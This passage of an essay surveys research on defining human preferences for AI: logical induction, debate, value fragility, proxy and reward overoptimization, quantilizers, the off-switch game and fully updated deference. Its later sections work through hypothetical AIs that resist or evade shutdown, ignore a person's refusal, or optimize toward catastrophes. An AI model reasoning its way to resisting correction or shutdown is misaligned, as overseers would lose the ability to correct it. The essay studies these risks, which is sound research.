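We need another kind of evidence to find out how much attention raters are paying. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The right answers were known, so he could compare people directly, and the most sensitive person responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive. He could infer almost nothing about the size of the difference from their choices, but he could infer it from their speed, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. They took 2.2 seconds on average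 when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging a chatbot's answers, but companies that collect comparisons usually record these times already, so testing the idea on real feedback would cost them very little.

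## How an AI can check its estimates against a definition it cannot compute

An AI with a mistaken model of how people choose would do less harm if it could catch its own mistakes. A formal definition of preference ought to help, but the AI can't compute everything the definition implies, so it can't always check its estimates against the right answers.

Chess programs also work with a definition they cannot compute. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and in principle a program could find it by listing every way the game could continue, marking each ending as a win, loss or draw, and working backwards. Claude Shannon described this procedure in 1950, but no computer can carry it out for a whole game because there are far too many continuations. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that the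 description still matters, because without it we would struggle to justify confidence in any practical method of playing.

An AI that cannot compute a definition of Ann's preferences could still prove some of the definition's consequences and discard estimates that conflict with them. Chess players can check their estimates in a similar way. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, so we can see how often the rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns misleads players in those positions. In a position with more pieces, a player who finds a forced checkmate in three moves has proved that any estimate rating the position as equal is wrong, even if she couldn't say who is winning in most other positions.

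### Acting before the answer is in

Kosoy worried that when a definition is based on a very long deliberation, predicting the result exactly might be infeasible. It might also be hard to say what counts as a valid approximate prediction without first solving the original problem in some other way. Christiano replied that if U is the output of the deliberation, the AI should take the action with the highest expected U, given its uncertainty about U, and doesn't have to settle on a prediction.

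Suppose an employer has offered Ann the job abroad, and her assistant has to reply. The assistant has every fact about Ann that the definition refers to, but it hasn't finished working out what follows from them. Let L be the claim that, under the definition, the job matters more to Ann than being near her father. Accepting the job (action a) is worth 10 if L is true and −20 if L is false. Asking for a part-time post near home (action b) is worth 2 either way. The assistant gives L a 70% chance.

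An assistant that maximises expected U chooses b, which is worth 2, because accepting the job is worth only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. It would accept the job only if it gave L a probability of more than 22/30, or about 73%. An assistant that predicted the answer and acted on its prediction would instead assume that L is true and accept the job.

The assistant could also work out whether L is true before it replies. There is a 70% chance that it finds L is true and accepts the job, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance that it finds L is false and chooses b, which is worth 2. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so the answer is worth up to 5.6 units of computing time and delay. Even a rough check would help a lot. With a method that is right 90% of the time, the assistant would average 6.38.

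Other questions are worth nothing. Suppose the assistant isn't sure whether b is worth 1.5 or 2.5. Either figure is higher than the 1 it expects from accepting the job, so knowing the right one wouldn't change its reply. The assistant can therefore use the definition to decide what to think about before it knows what the definition implies. (It would also have to estimate the 10, the −20 and the 2, since they are consequences of the definition too.)

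*Indirect decision theory* extends the idea by having the person judge actions instead of possible worlds. Her reflection then also has to settle which beliefs and which decision theory to use, so designers don't have to choose these in advance. She needs to understand the consequences of each action only about as well as the AI does. If she would approve of an action because of a benefit the AI can't anticipate, her approval doesn't affect what the AI does. Her disapproval of an action because of a harm the AI can't anticipate also has no effect, which is more worrying.

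The AI needs evidence about a deliberation that nobody will ever run. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's construction suggested that the AI must roughly understand what the definition is about, and could then learn more by watching people or asking them questions. For example, if Ann turned down three jobs abroad in a row, the assistant should probably lower its estimate of L.

### Uncertainty about what follows

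Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the assistant to give L a 70% chance. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The definition and the facts about Ann imply either L or its opposite, so an assistant that is certain of the definition and the facts must also be certain whether L is true, even if the calculation would take a thousand years.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a box containing a machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't tell where the ball will come out. Even with the complete blueprint, she might not know, because the machine is too complicated to trace. She would then have logical uncertainty, which she could reduce by thinking, without observing anything new. Mathematicians often have this kind of uncertainty about a conjecture, which they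 may have good reason to believe even though nobody has proved it.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for this kind of reasoning, based on a stock market. Every mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so the assistant would trade shares in L at 70 cents. A theorem-prover slowly publishes proofs, and traders try to profit from the prices in the meantime. Each trader is a program whose daily running time can grow only polynomially with the number of the day. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses.

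A trader can make money without knowing which claims are true. If L costs 70 cents and its opposite costs 20, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and is certain to collect $1. To avoid losing money to such traders forever, the reasoner has to remove inconsistencies from its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this standard, and prove that any algorithm that meets it has many other good properties. One is that every price eventually settles. If the price of L swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The final prices are also consistent with one another, so if L implies some other claim, L can't end up with a higher price than that claim.

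The prices can become accurate long before the proofs are found. If a program can quickly generate a series of provable claims, one for each day, the price of each day's claim on that day gets closer and closer to $1, even if the proofs won't appear for a very long time. If 70% of a series of claims will turn out to be true, and no efficient method can pick out which, their prices approach 70 cents. The assistant could reasonably get its 70% this way. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove L, its final price is strictly between $0 and $1, so the assistant never becomes certain.

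Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that people have wanted from this kind of reasoning. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, that a computer can run the method and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and the other ten follow from these two.

### No guarantee by Friday

If Ann's employer wants a reply by Friday, she can't use any of these theorems to tell how accurate the price of L will be by then. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, because traders can make only a limited profit in a limited time.

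There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a rule could take any claim and any price below $1 and calculate a day after which the claim, if provable, would always cost more than that price. We could then test any claim by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the claim is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles somewhere below $1, so it will eventually be lower than a provable claim's price could be under the rule. This would give us a mechanical way to find out whether any claim is provable, which logicians showed in the 1930s is impossible.

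That result is about a rule for all claims, but some individual claims do have a time limit. If L is about a program that is certain to stop, we can settle it by running the program. This is little help, though, if the program simulates centuries of thought on imaginary computers.

Another limitation is that logical induction would spend no extra effort on L, even though the assistant calculated that settling L is worth 5.6. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is no obvious way to direct their algorithm to a particular question. They suggest that a separate program might decide what to work on and consult a logical inductor about which facts are likely to be related. They don't intend the algorithm for practical use, because it is far too slow. But it shows that some ways of estimating an answer nobody has computed can be better than others, which must be true if the assistant's 70% is to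 be more than a guess.

### How much computation it takes

Kosoy doubted that anyone could build an AI to pursue an arbitrary goal that it can't evaluate, and preferred goals for which a program can efficiently produce sample questions together with their answers. Someone who makes a jigsaw by cutting up a picture knows the solution without solving the puzzle. Similarly, Kosoy proposed to invent agents with known utility functions, generate records of their behaviour, and train a system to recover the utility functions from the records. The system would then study real people. Christiano's long deliberation seems to offer no such sample answers, because nobody can run it even once.

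Christiano replied that people can pursue goals of this kind "to the best of their abilities", and this would be good enough for an AI. The AI only has to be really effective at more immediate tasks, such as gathering resources. Kosoy thought people's intuitions about formal statements are reliable only when the statements have short proofs or refutations, and a claim about the outcome of a very long deliberation probably has neither.

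Christiano raised a further objection, which applies even to an AI that has the whole utility function. Suppose Ann would hate to send anyone a document containing a hidden message. Hiding a message is easy, but a well-hidden one looks just like random noise, so the AI may be unable to tell which documents she would object to. Kosoy had expected sample answers to be enough, but accepted that they would only train an AI to predict scores, not to find actions with high scores. Designers would also need an efficient way to score any action the AI proposed.

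A weak judge can sometimes check a calculation that it could never do. Suppose one AI says that a calculation with a trillion steps ends in 7, and another says it ends in 8. The judge asks both what the calculation looked like halfway through. If their answers differ, the mistake is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. After about 40 rounds of halving, the AIs disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

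This is the idea behind "debate", a proposal for supervising AIs that are more capable than their judges. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, points out that results of this kind apply to mathematically precise problems, and that debate requires the human judge to be correct and unbiased. The two AIs must also know what the calculation looks like halfway through, which they couldn't if it were a simulation too long for anyone to run. Debate would therefore help most when the AI can compute a consequence of the definition and its designers can't.

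### How much communication it takes

Nayebi's own results are about how many messages it takes for people and AIs to agree. N agents start with different beliefs and discuss M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible situation. They agree if, for each objective, the average values they expect differ by at most ε. The chance that they fail to agree on everything must be at most δ. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can manage this with a number of messages of the order of

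M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²),

where D is the number of possible situations. For one person, one AI and one objective, this comes to the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²).

D appears because the agents start from different beliefs. As they talk, some messages surprise the listener and rule out situations she had thought possible. After at most about N × D surprises, their beliefs are compatible with a shared starting point. Scott Aaronson had already shown that two agents who share a starting point can agree in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D.

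D can be enormous. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2^100 possible situations, or about 10^30. Sending that many messages at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. That many is always enough for Nayebi's method, but a cleverer method might need far fewer.

Nayebi also proves that, in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits. To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose that Ann and her assistant each have a secret number between 0 and 1 and want to agree on the average of the two to within 0.01. If they say nothing, there is about a 4% chance that their estimates are that close. Each bit they exchange can at best double this chance, so they need at least five bits to reach 95%. A million unrelated objectives would take at least five million bits. A computer can send that many in an instant, but if Ann had to supply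 them by answering a yes-or-no question every ten seconds, it would take her a year and a half without sleep.

For bigger groups, Nayebi gets the N² by adding up what every pair of agents needs. That looks too pessimistic, because one agent could collect everybody's numbers and send back the total, and the number of bits would then grow only a little faster than N. The dependence on M is more convincing, at least for unrelated objectives. Ann's preferences are presumably closely related, so an assistant that understood why she wanted a few things could work out many others without asking.

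These agents are also perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi's protocols become exponentially slower as the numbers of situations, agents and objectives grow. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that anyone is right, since Ann and her assistant could agree completely about what she wants and both be mistaken about what she would conclude on reflection.

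### Would anyone notice a mistake?

Jessica Taylor, who co-developed logical induction, doubted that Kosoy's plan to infer a person's values from a model of that person would work, because there would be no feedback to show whether the procedure for extracting the values was wrong. Researchers would have to get the cognitive science, the decision theory and the starting assumptions about the world right at the first attempt. Taylor contrasted this with predicting what people will do in the near future. If an AI predicts that Ann will order soup for lunch, its designers can check what she orders, but they can never check a conclusion that she would value solitude after a century of reflection.

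Taylor thought a more cautious procedure might be possible, one that keeps a class of models of human error and looks for actions that do reasonably well under all of them. This would avoid relying on a single model, but somebody would still have to decide which models belong in the class. If the class includes a model in which Tom hates coffee and always picks the worst drink, nothing the assistant brings him will do well under every model.

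Kosoy replied that researchers don't have to finish the psychology first. If they can say what would make it successful, they can put those criteria into the AI's goal and leave the research to the AI. This is a good answer to the complaint that the work is too large, because an AI may be a much better psychologist than we are, but it is a less convincing answer to the complaint about feedback. Accurate prediction can't be the only criterion, since Mindermann and Armstrong showed that opposite accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour. The criteria must also define what counts as a mistake, and if that definition is wrong, the AI will study the wrong question, however good its research is.

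Kosoy agreed that testing would be very hard but thought that some tests were possible. A very capable program for answering mathematical questions could take two precisely described scenarios and work out which one a proposed utility function ranks higher. For example, we could describe two simple worlds that differ only in whether one person is in pain, and reject any utility function that ranks the world with pain higher. Kosoy admitted that this would work only for simple scenarios, which leaves plenty of room for an AI to satisfy the function in a way nobody intended.

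These tests provide some of the feedback that Taylor said was missing. They compare the definition with our judgement in cases where we can both calculate what the definition implies and say what it should imply. The remaining disagreement is about how much we can infer about other cases from good results in these.

### From easy cases to hard ones

If we could draw test cases at random from all the decisions the AI will ever have to make, a procedure that is wrong in 1% of cases would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. But we can check only simple, familiar cases, and passing those is weak evidence that a procedure will also be right in strange ones.

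Suppose we are testing two rules for how much Ann values x weeks of holiday a year. One rule says x. The other says

x − x(x − 1)(x − 2).

Both rules give 0, 1 and 2 for zero, one and two weeks, which are the only cases we have checked. For ten weeks, the first gives 10 and the second gives −710. If we already had good reason to think the right rule was a straight line, any two of these checks would identify it. Otherwise, no finite number of checks would be enough, because some other curve always passes through the same points.

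Kosoy similarly argued that if there are principled reasons to think a utility function is correct, tests on simple scenarios are much stronger evidence than they would be for an AI built from rules of thumb. That seems right, but most of the confidence then comes from the principled reasons, which the tests can't provide.

Kosoy's plan to train on invented agents has the same difficulty. We can check the system's answers about the invented agents because we chose their utility functions, but we want to use the system on people. Kosoy thought that the invented agents needed to be only as complex as the AI's own models of people. Christiano thought they would have to be indistinguishable from people as far as the AI could tell, a much stricter requirement. For example, an AI can notice that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't work out how to solve them as people do, so it could distinguish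 people from invented agents that can't solve them. Christiano also suspected that we would build powerful AI before we could simulate anything even vaguely human.

We could instead compare several definitions with one another. Kosoy expected all the reasonable ways of extracting a utility function to give similar results, much as scientists with slightly different ideas of simplicity end up with similar theories. *Why we need a theory of human values* is more pessimistic. What people choose, what they say they want and what they later regret roughly agree in typical situations, but may all conflict in extreme ones. Asking which one to follow is then of little use, because perhaps none of them still tracks anything fundamental. We can't simply tell an AI to avoid extreme situations, because we want it to bring some of them about. For example, a world without absolute poverty would be extreme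 compared with everything people have experienced.

So agreement in checkable cases supports an estimate in an uncheckable one to the extent that we have reason to think the same explanation applies in both. Ann's dislike of pain probably works much the same way in a city on Mars as at home. It is harder to say whether her idea of a good friendship would still make sense if she could copy her friends.

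### When the definition is wrong

Suppose the designers define Ann's taste in lunch as whatever she ate most often in March. She had dental surgery that month and ate mostly soup. Her assistant goes through every receipt and correctly concludes that, by this definition, she prefers soup. Checking again will always give the same answer, because the assistant is comparing its estimate with the definition, and the two match.

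Ann complains that she can't stand soup. The assistant may understand her perfectly and may even have predicted the complaint, but what she says in June isn't evidence about what she ate in March. Asking her whether this was the definition she had in mind would also have no value to the assistant, by the same calculation that gave settling L a value of 5.6. Suppose the definition gives soup a value of 10 and salad a value of 0. The assistant serves soup whether she says yes or no, because her answer doesn't change those values.

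The assistant could discover that a definition contradicts itself or leaves some question unanswered. But if the definition is consistent and describes the wrong thing, working out more of its consequences won't reveal the problem, just as analysing more chess positions wouldn't reveal that the players had meant to play draughts. Somebody has to compare the consequences with a standard outside the definition, such as what Ann says when her lunch arrives.

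The designers could write that standard into the definition, for example by saying that her later objections override the receipts. Asking her would then be useful, and the assistant would stop serving soup. But the designers would also have to define what counts as an objection, and whether it still counts if she is tired, misinformed or pressured by someone else. If they get that wrong, the assistant has no more reason to correct the mistake than it had to stop serving soup under the original definition.

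## Whether an AI can safely act on an imperfect estimate

An assistant that serves soup to someone who hates it does little harm and may still be worth having. Some researchers expect far more powerful systems to be worth having despite their errors too. Kosoy thought a reasonable approximation of human values would suffice if it was precise enough to lead to a very good future and not a terrible one. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Stuart Russell said that an AI whose utility function was 0.1% wrong would probably still do much better for us than we could do on our own.

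Russell used "0.1% wrong" to mean that people would get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. The claim is hard to dispute on that definition, but the definition measures an error by its consequences, which nobody sees until the AI has acted. Before then, designers can only measure how closely the estimate agrees with people's judgements in the cases they check. This leaves open whether close agreement in those cases guarantees good results.

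An AI could safely act on an imperfect estimate if the estimate were nearly right about every possible outcome. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the estimate is never off by more than 0.01. The AI picks the outcome with the highest estimate. That outcome may be worth 0.01 less than the AI thinks, and the truly best one may be worth 0.01 more, so people lose at most 0.02. But designers can usually show only that large errors are rare, and one large error can be enough to make the AI choose badly, because an AI that searches for the highest estimate will tend to find whatever outcome it overrates the most.

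### A test that a dangerous estimate can pass

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an AI until its values pass some test of closeness to human values, and then let it act on the world. Let f be the human value function and g the AI's. An "optimizer" with power k starts with a probability for each state of the world and shifts those probabilities towards states where g is high. When k = 0, it changes nothing. As k increases, the average of g never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states where g is highest. One such optimizer multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k g) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

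g is called catastrophic if unlimited power drives the average of f to its lowest possible value, whichever optimizer the AI uses and whatever the starting probabilities. For milder disasters, g is called "η-catastrophic" if the average of f always ends up at or below a chosen level η.

In their example, an AI controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
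|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it rates the fourth, a crash, highest. If all four start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% and the average value to people is 0.5. Under the exponential rule with k = 10, that chance rises to 70% and the average value falls to 0.26. At k = 50, the chance is 99% and the average value is below 0.01.

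Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can pass the test in any finite world where people prefer some states to others but consider none perfect, as long as the test allows disagreement about at least one state. One state is a share of 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. A stricter test would admit only f itself. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, so an AI could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still rank the worst one highest.

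The test can allow more disagreement if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic function then has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other, so the threshold rises to (number of perfect states + 1)/|X|, as long as people's values have at least three levels. In a world with 100 states, 20 of them perfect, a test that allows 20% disagreement would reject every catastrophic function. But a function counts as catastrophic only if every optimizer of it would choose a catastrophe. Suppose people considered it perfect for both trains to go straight, and the AI gave a value of 1 to both that setting and the crash. Some optimizers would choose the first and some the second, so the function wouldn't count as catastrophic, even though optimizing it could cause a crash.

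For continuous worlds the result is worse. A function passes if it rarely differs from f by more than some tolerance, and Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic functions can pass however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. The proof adds a thin spike to f at the worst state, raising its value there to 1, and makes some smaller adjustments. In a world with ten dimensions, a spike that spans a tenth of each dimension fills one ten-billionth of the space. A million random checks would have a 99.99% chance of missing it.

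These theorems prove that a bad function can pass, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked function isn't particularly natural, and that they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, we would need to know which functions training tends to produce. Trained systems seem to favour simple functions, which is mildly reassuring, because human values with a spike at the worst state are more complicated than human values without one. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, as with the competing explanations of Tom's coffee.

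Random checks are also a poor way to look for a spike. Designers could instead ask the AI which setting it rates highest. This works much better when people can recognise a terrible outcome on inspection, such as a crash at the top of the list. It doesn't help with bad outcomes that look good to people, and the AI has to wait for an answer before it acts.

### Leaving something out or giving it the wrong weight

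Designers seem more likely to leave something out of a reward function than to give it a spike. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied an AI whose reward function covers only some of the features of the world that people care about, when limited resources force trade-offs between them. They proved that if the AI reaches the state that maximizes its reward function, every omitted feature ends up as low as possible, because any resources spent on it could have gone to a feature the reward function includes.

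In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true value of a state is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that counts only happiness pushes it up to about 4.25 and beauty down to 0. This lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, so even a very crude goal can improve matters.

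Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted a general condition under which pursuing an incomplete goal does serious harm. Their condition is, roughly, that for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good don't go on forever in any direction. They proved that under this condition the harm can be arbitrarily large, provided some ignored feature can fall far enough. Neth thinks the condition is too weak, because an ignored feature may have a floor that prevents it from falling very far, as beauty does in the example. Neth also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and incomplete goals can do harm under those too.

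Neth proposes two replacements. The first, "Minimal Balance", requires every truly best state to contain more than the minimum of some ignored feature. The AI then never reaches a best state, though it may still improve on the present. The second, "Actual Balance", requires that the world now has more than the minimum of some ignored feature, and that every feasible state with the minimum of it would be worse than the present. If so, the AI eventually leaves us worse off than when it started. Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty, since no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if the world starts with 2 of each.

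Actual Balance seems plausible for human life as a whole. We already have some friendship, health and freedom, and most people would rather keep things as they are than lose any of these completely to get more of something else. But Neth points out that these results concern only where the process ends, not how long the AI would improve things before making them worse.

Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that cares about everything people care about but gives some of it the wrong weight. Such an AI always ends up in a state where one feature can improve only if another gets worse, but people may still dislike the balance it strikes. An AI that runs a restaurant might care about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and still decide to serve as many meals as possible to people who hate them. The worst that can happen depends on how bad the worst of these trade-offs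 is. A complete catastrophe requires a state that is achievable with the available resources and is neither better nor worse than any other in every respect. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural.

In Neth's example, we can calculate how much worse the outcome is when the weights are wrong. The state that maximises w x + y satisfies 2^x = w · 2^y.

| What the AI maximises | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
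|---|---|---|---|
| x + y (the true value) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2x + y | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10x + y | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving happiness twice its proper weight loses less than 3% of the value, whereas ignoring beauty loses 36%. This gives the optimists some support, but the result depends on the trade-off getting steeper as one feature increases. If the only limit were that x + y is at most 5, and the true value were 2x + y, an AI that maximised x + 2y would put everything into y and achieve a value of 5 instead of 10.

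### Searching less hard

A learned reward function can have a tiny average error on its training data and still lead to large losses. Suppose a chatbot's reward function is accurate except that it overrates one strange kind of answer by 10 units. If that kind makes up one in 100,000 of the training answers, the average error is only 0.0001. But a chatbot that maximises this reward may learn to give that kind of answer every time, which raises the average error to 10 units.

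Experiments show a similar pattern. In 2023, Gao and colleagues trained GPT-3 language models against a simplified reward model. As they optimised harder, the learned reward kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. The size of this fall followed regular mathematical laws. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so we can't use their figures to predict when more optimisation would start to lower the true reward in a current system.

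If the harm comes from searching too hard for the highest-rated option, an AI could search less hard. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of its options instead of taking the one it rates highest. In the junction with 20 switches, suppose that only one of the million settings causes a crash and that the AI wrongly rates it highest. An AI that maximises its estimate will choose the crash. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks from about 10,000 settings, so the chance of a crash is about one in 10,000.

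More generally, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any given option as an AI picking at random from the whole list. That limit is useful only if disasters are rare on the list. If 0.5% of the settings caused crashes and the AI mistakenly ranked them all in the top 1%, half of the settings it chose from would cause crashes. Small risks also add up over many decisions. If each decision has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a crash, at least one crash becomes more likely than not after about 7,000 decisions.

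A quantilizer can also perform worse. If the values of the safe settings were evenly spread between 0 and 0.9, a quantilizer with q = 1% would average about 0.8955, almost as good as the best setting. But if someone wanted a cure for a disease and only one plan in a million would work, the same quantilizer would pick that plan about once in 10,000 attempts, even if its estimates were perfect. It can't distinguish a plan that is exceptionally good from one that only looks that way because of an error. Cross and colleagues still recommend designs of this kind, partly because such designs may be easier to redirect when people discover a mistake.

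Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested changing the goal over time. For a while, their AI increases the feature that currently matters most at the expense of the one that matters least, holding everything else constant. People then give it a new pair. They proved that this leads to the best state under their condition. Neth replies that people would have to measure how much each feature matters in every state, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need an incomplete goal. Repeated correction is still appealing, but it works only if the AI lets people change its goal.

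### Why an uncertain AI might let people stop it

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and an AI both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. The AI learns about it from her actions. Since she knows the AI is learning, she can also choose actions that teach the AI.

Even perfect behaviour may leave an AI in doubt about a person's goal if the person isn't choosing actions to reveal it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for an AI deciding between two possible goals. Suppose Ann fills the kettle. If she wants tea, that is the only sensible first step. If any hot drink would do, she was equally likely to turn on the coffee machine. An AI that began with even odds should now be two-thirds sure that she wants tea, and this action can't make it any surer, however reliable Ann is. But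 if they both understand that a person who would accept any hot drink starts the coffee machine, filling the kettle shows that Ann wants tea.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to study whether an AI would let someone turn it off. The AI can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing its plan and letting the person allow it or press the switch. An AI that is certain what the person wants will defer only if it thinks she never makes a mistake. An uncertain AI has a reason to defer because it can learn about her preferences from her decision.

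*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Ann. Suppose the assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is then worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Ann approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

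Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never does worse by deferring to a person who decides perfectly, and that it does strictly better if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad for her. Even an AI that is 90% confident its plan is good gains a little by checking, as long as checking has no downside.

### When the person can make mistakes

People also press the wrong button, misunderstand plans and change their minds when they are tired. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Ann with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that she makes the wrong decision about it with probability e. If the assistant acts without asking, the average result is

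0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it defers, Ann allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the average is

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The assistant defers if e, the chance that Ann is wrong, is below 0.4. If it later becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the assistant defers only if e is below 0.05. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal, an assistant that leans towards acting defers only if it thinks Ann is less likely to be wrong than it is itself.

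That is often how we would want an AI to behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for cases where the AI's beliefs about the value of an action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × (how strongly the person responds to value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the AI).

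The first part is how much more likely she becomes to allow an action as it gets better, multiplied by the AI's uncertainty, σ². The second part is what the AI would expect to lose if the interruptions came at random. As the AI learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the first part.

Deference is much more fragile in Neth's main example because the stakes are unequal. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Ann, so the assistant is 90% sure that she would like it. She loses only 5 on average if the assistant books a hotel she dislikes, but 45 on average if she mistakenly refuses one she would like. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, where ε is the chance that her answer is misleading. The assistant therefore stops deferring once ε is above about 1.2%. Ann could easily mislead it that often by mishearing the question or not knowing her own mind.

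(An assistant that stops deferring might still listen to her. Neth points out that learning what Ann says and doing what she says are different things. At ε = 2%, the assistant has nothing to lose by hearing her answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but worse at finding something good to propose, and the loss grows with the number of options. Designers therefore can't make up for an imperfect estimate by making the AI as uncertain as possible. But some uncertainty is necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, an AI with no uncertainty will disable its off switch, and warns against using machine-learning models that don't represent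 uncertainty at all.

Neth also doubts that an AI would always want to learn. The theorem about deference resembles an older result by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, by the agent's own estimate. Good's result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Revising beliefs exactly is also too hard to compute in general, so a sensible AI would allow for some chance of error, and in some situations it should then refuse free information. It is hard to say how common these situations would be, but Neth argues that a proof of safety can't ignore them.

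### Once the AI has learned all it can

Suppose Ann is wrong one time in ten. The assistant defers to her when it is 60% sure that an action is good, but not when it is 95% sure. An AI that defers only because people know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned what they know. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The assistant may stop deferring to Ann long before that. Suppose it is only 60% sure, but expects that another month of watching Ann would let it judge actions like this one with an error rate of 1%. Ann wants to switch it off today. Letting her decide is worth 6 − 10 × 0.1 = 5. Staying on for a month against her wishes and then deciding for itself is worth 6 − 10 × 0.01 = 5.9, if the delay does not reduce that value. The assistant has a reason to resist now because it expects to know better later.

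Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the argument with three possible utility functions. In the version in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an AI thinks that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and starts making blue paperclips. A programmer shouts and runs for the off switch, so the AI rules out blue paperclips, but it doesn't know which of the other two products is right. Suppose the right product would be worth 10, an even mixture of the two 5, and whatever humans would do without the AI 6. The AI would rather be shut down than make the mixture. But it would prefer to avoid being shut down, find out which product is right, and make that, which is worth 10.

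Making the AI believe that it can't learn anything more from people might remove this option, but it would also remove the AI's reason to shut down. The AI was willing to shut down only because it thought people's behaviour reflected the right utility function, in which case it could learn from watching them. If it believes it can't learn more from them, it has no reason to think they would do better without it.

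None of this is harmful if the AI is learning the right thing. Ann gains too if her assistant can judge an action better than she can. In the paperclip story, the AI wrongly believes that humans want office supplies at all, and no amount of learning about colours will correct that. So the argument is mainly a reason to worry about AIs that are wrong in ways that evidence can't fix.

### Can evidence correct the AI?

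Russell replied that the paperclip story assumes a very strange AI. It could become certain of a terrible utility function only if it had started by assigning zero probability to every better one. A sensible AI would begin with broad, weak beliefs, and while it was unsure it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He saw no problem with observing if it was completely harmless. If it might cause harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the AI would have a reason to ask about that too.

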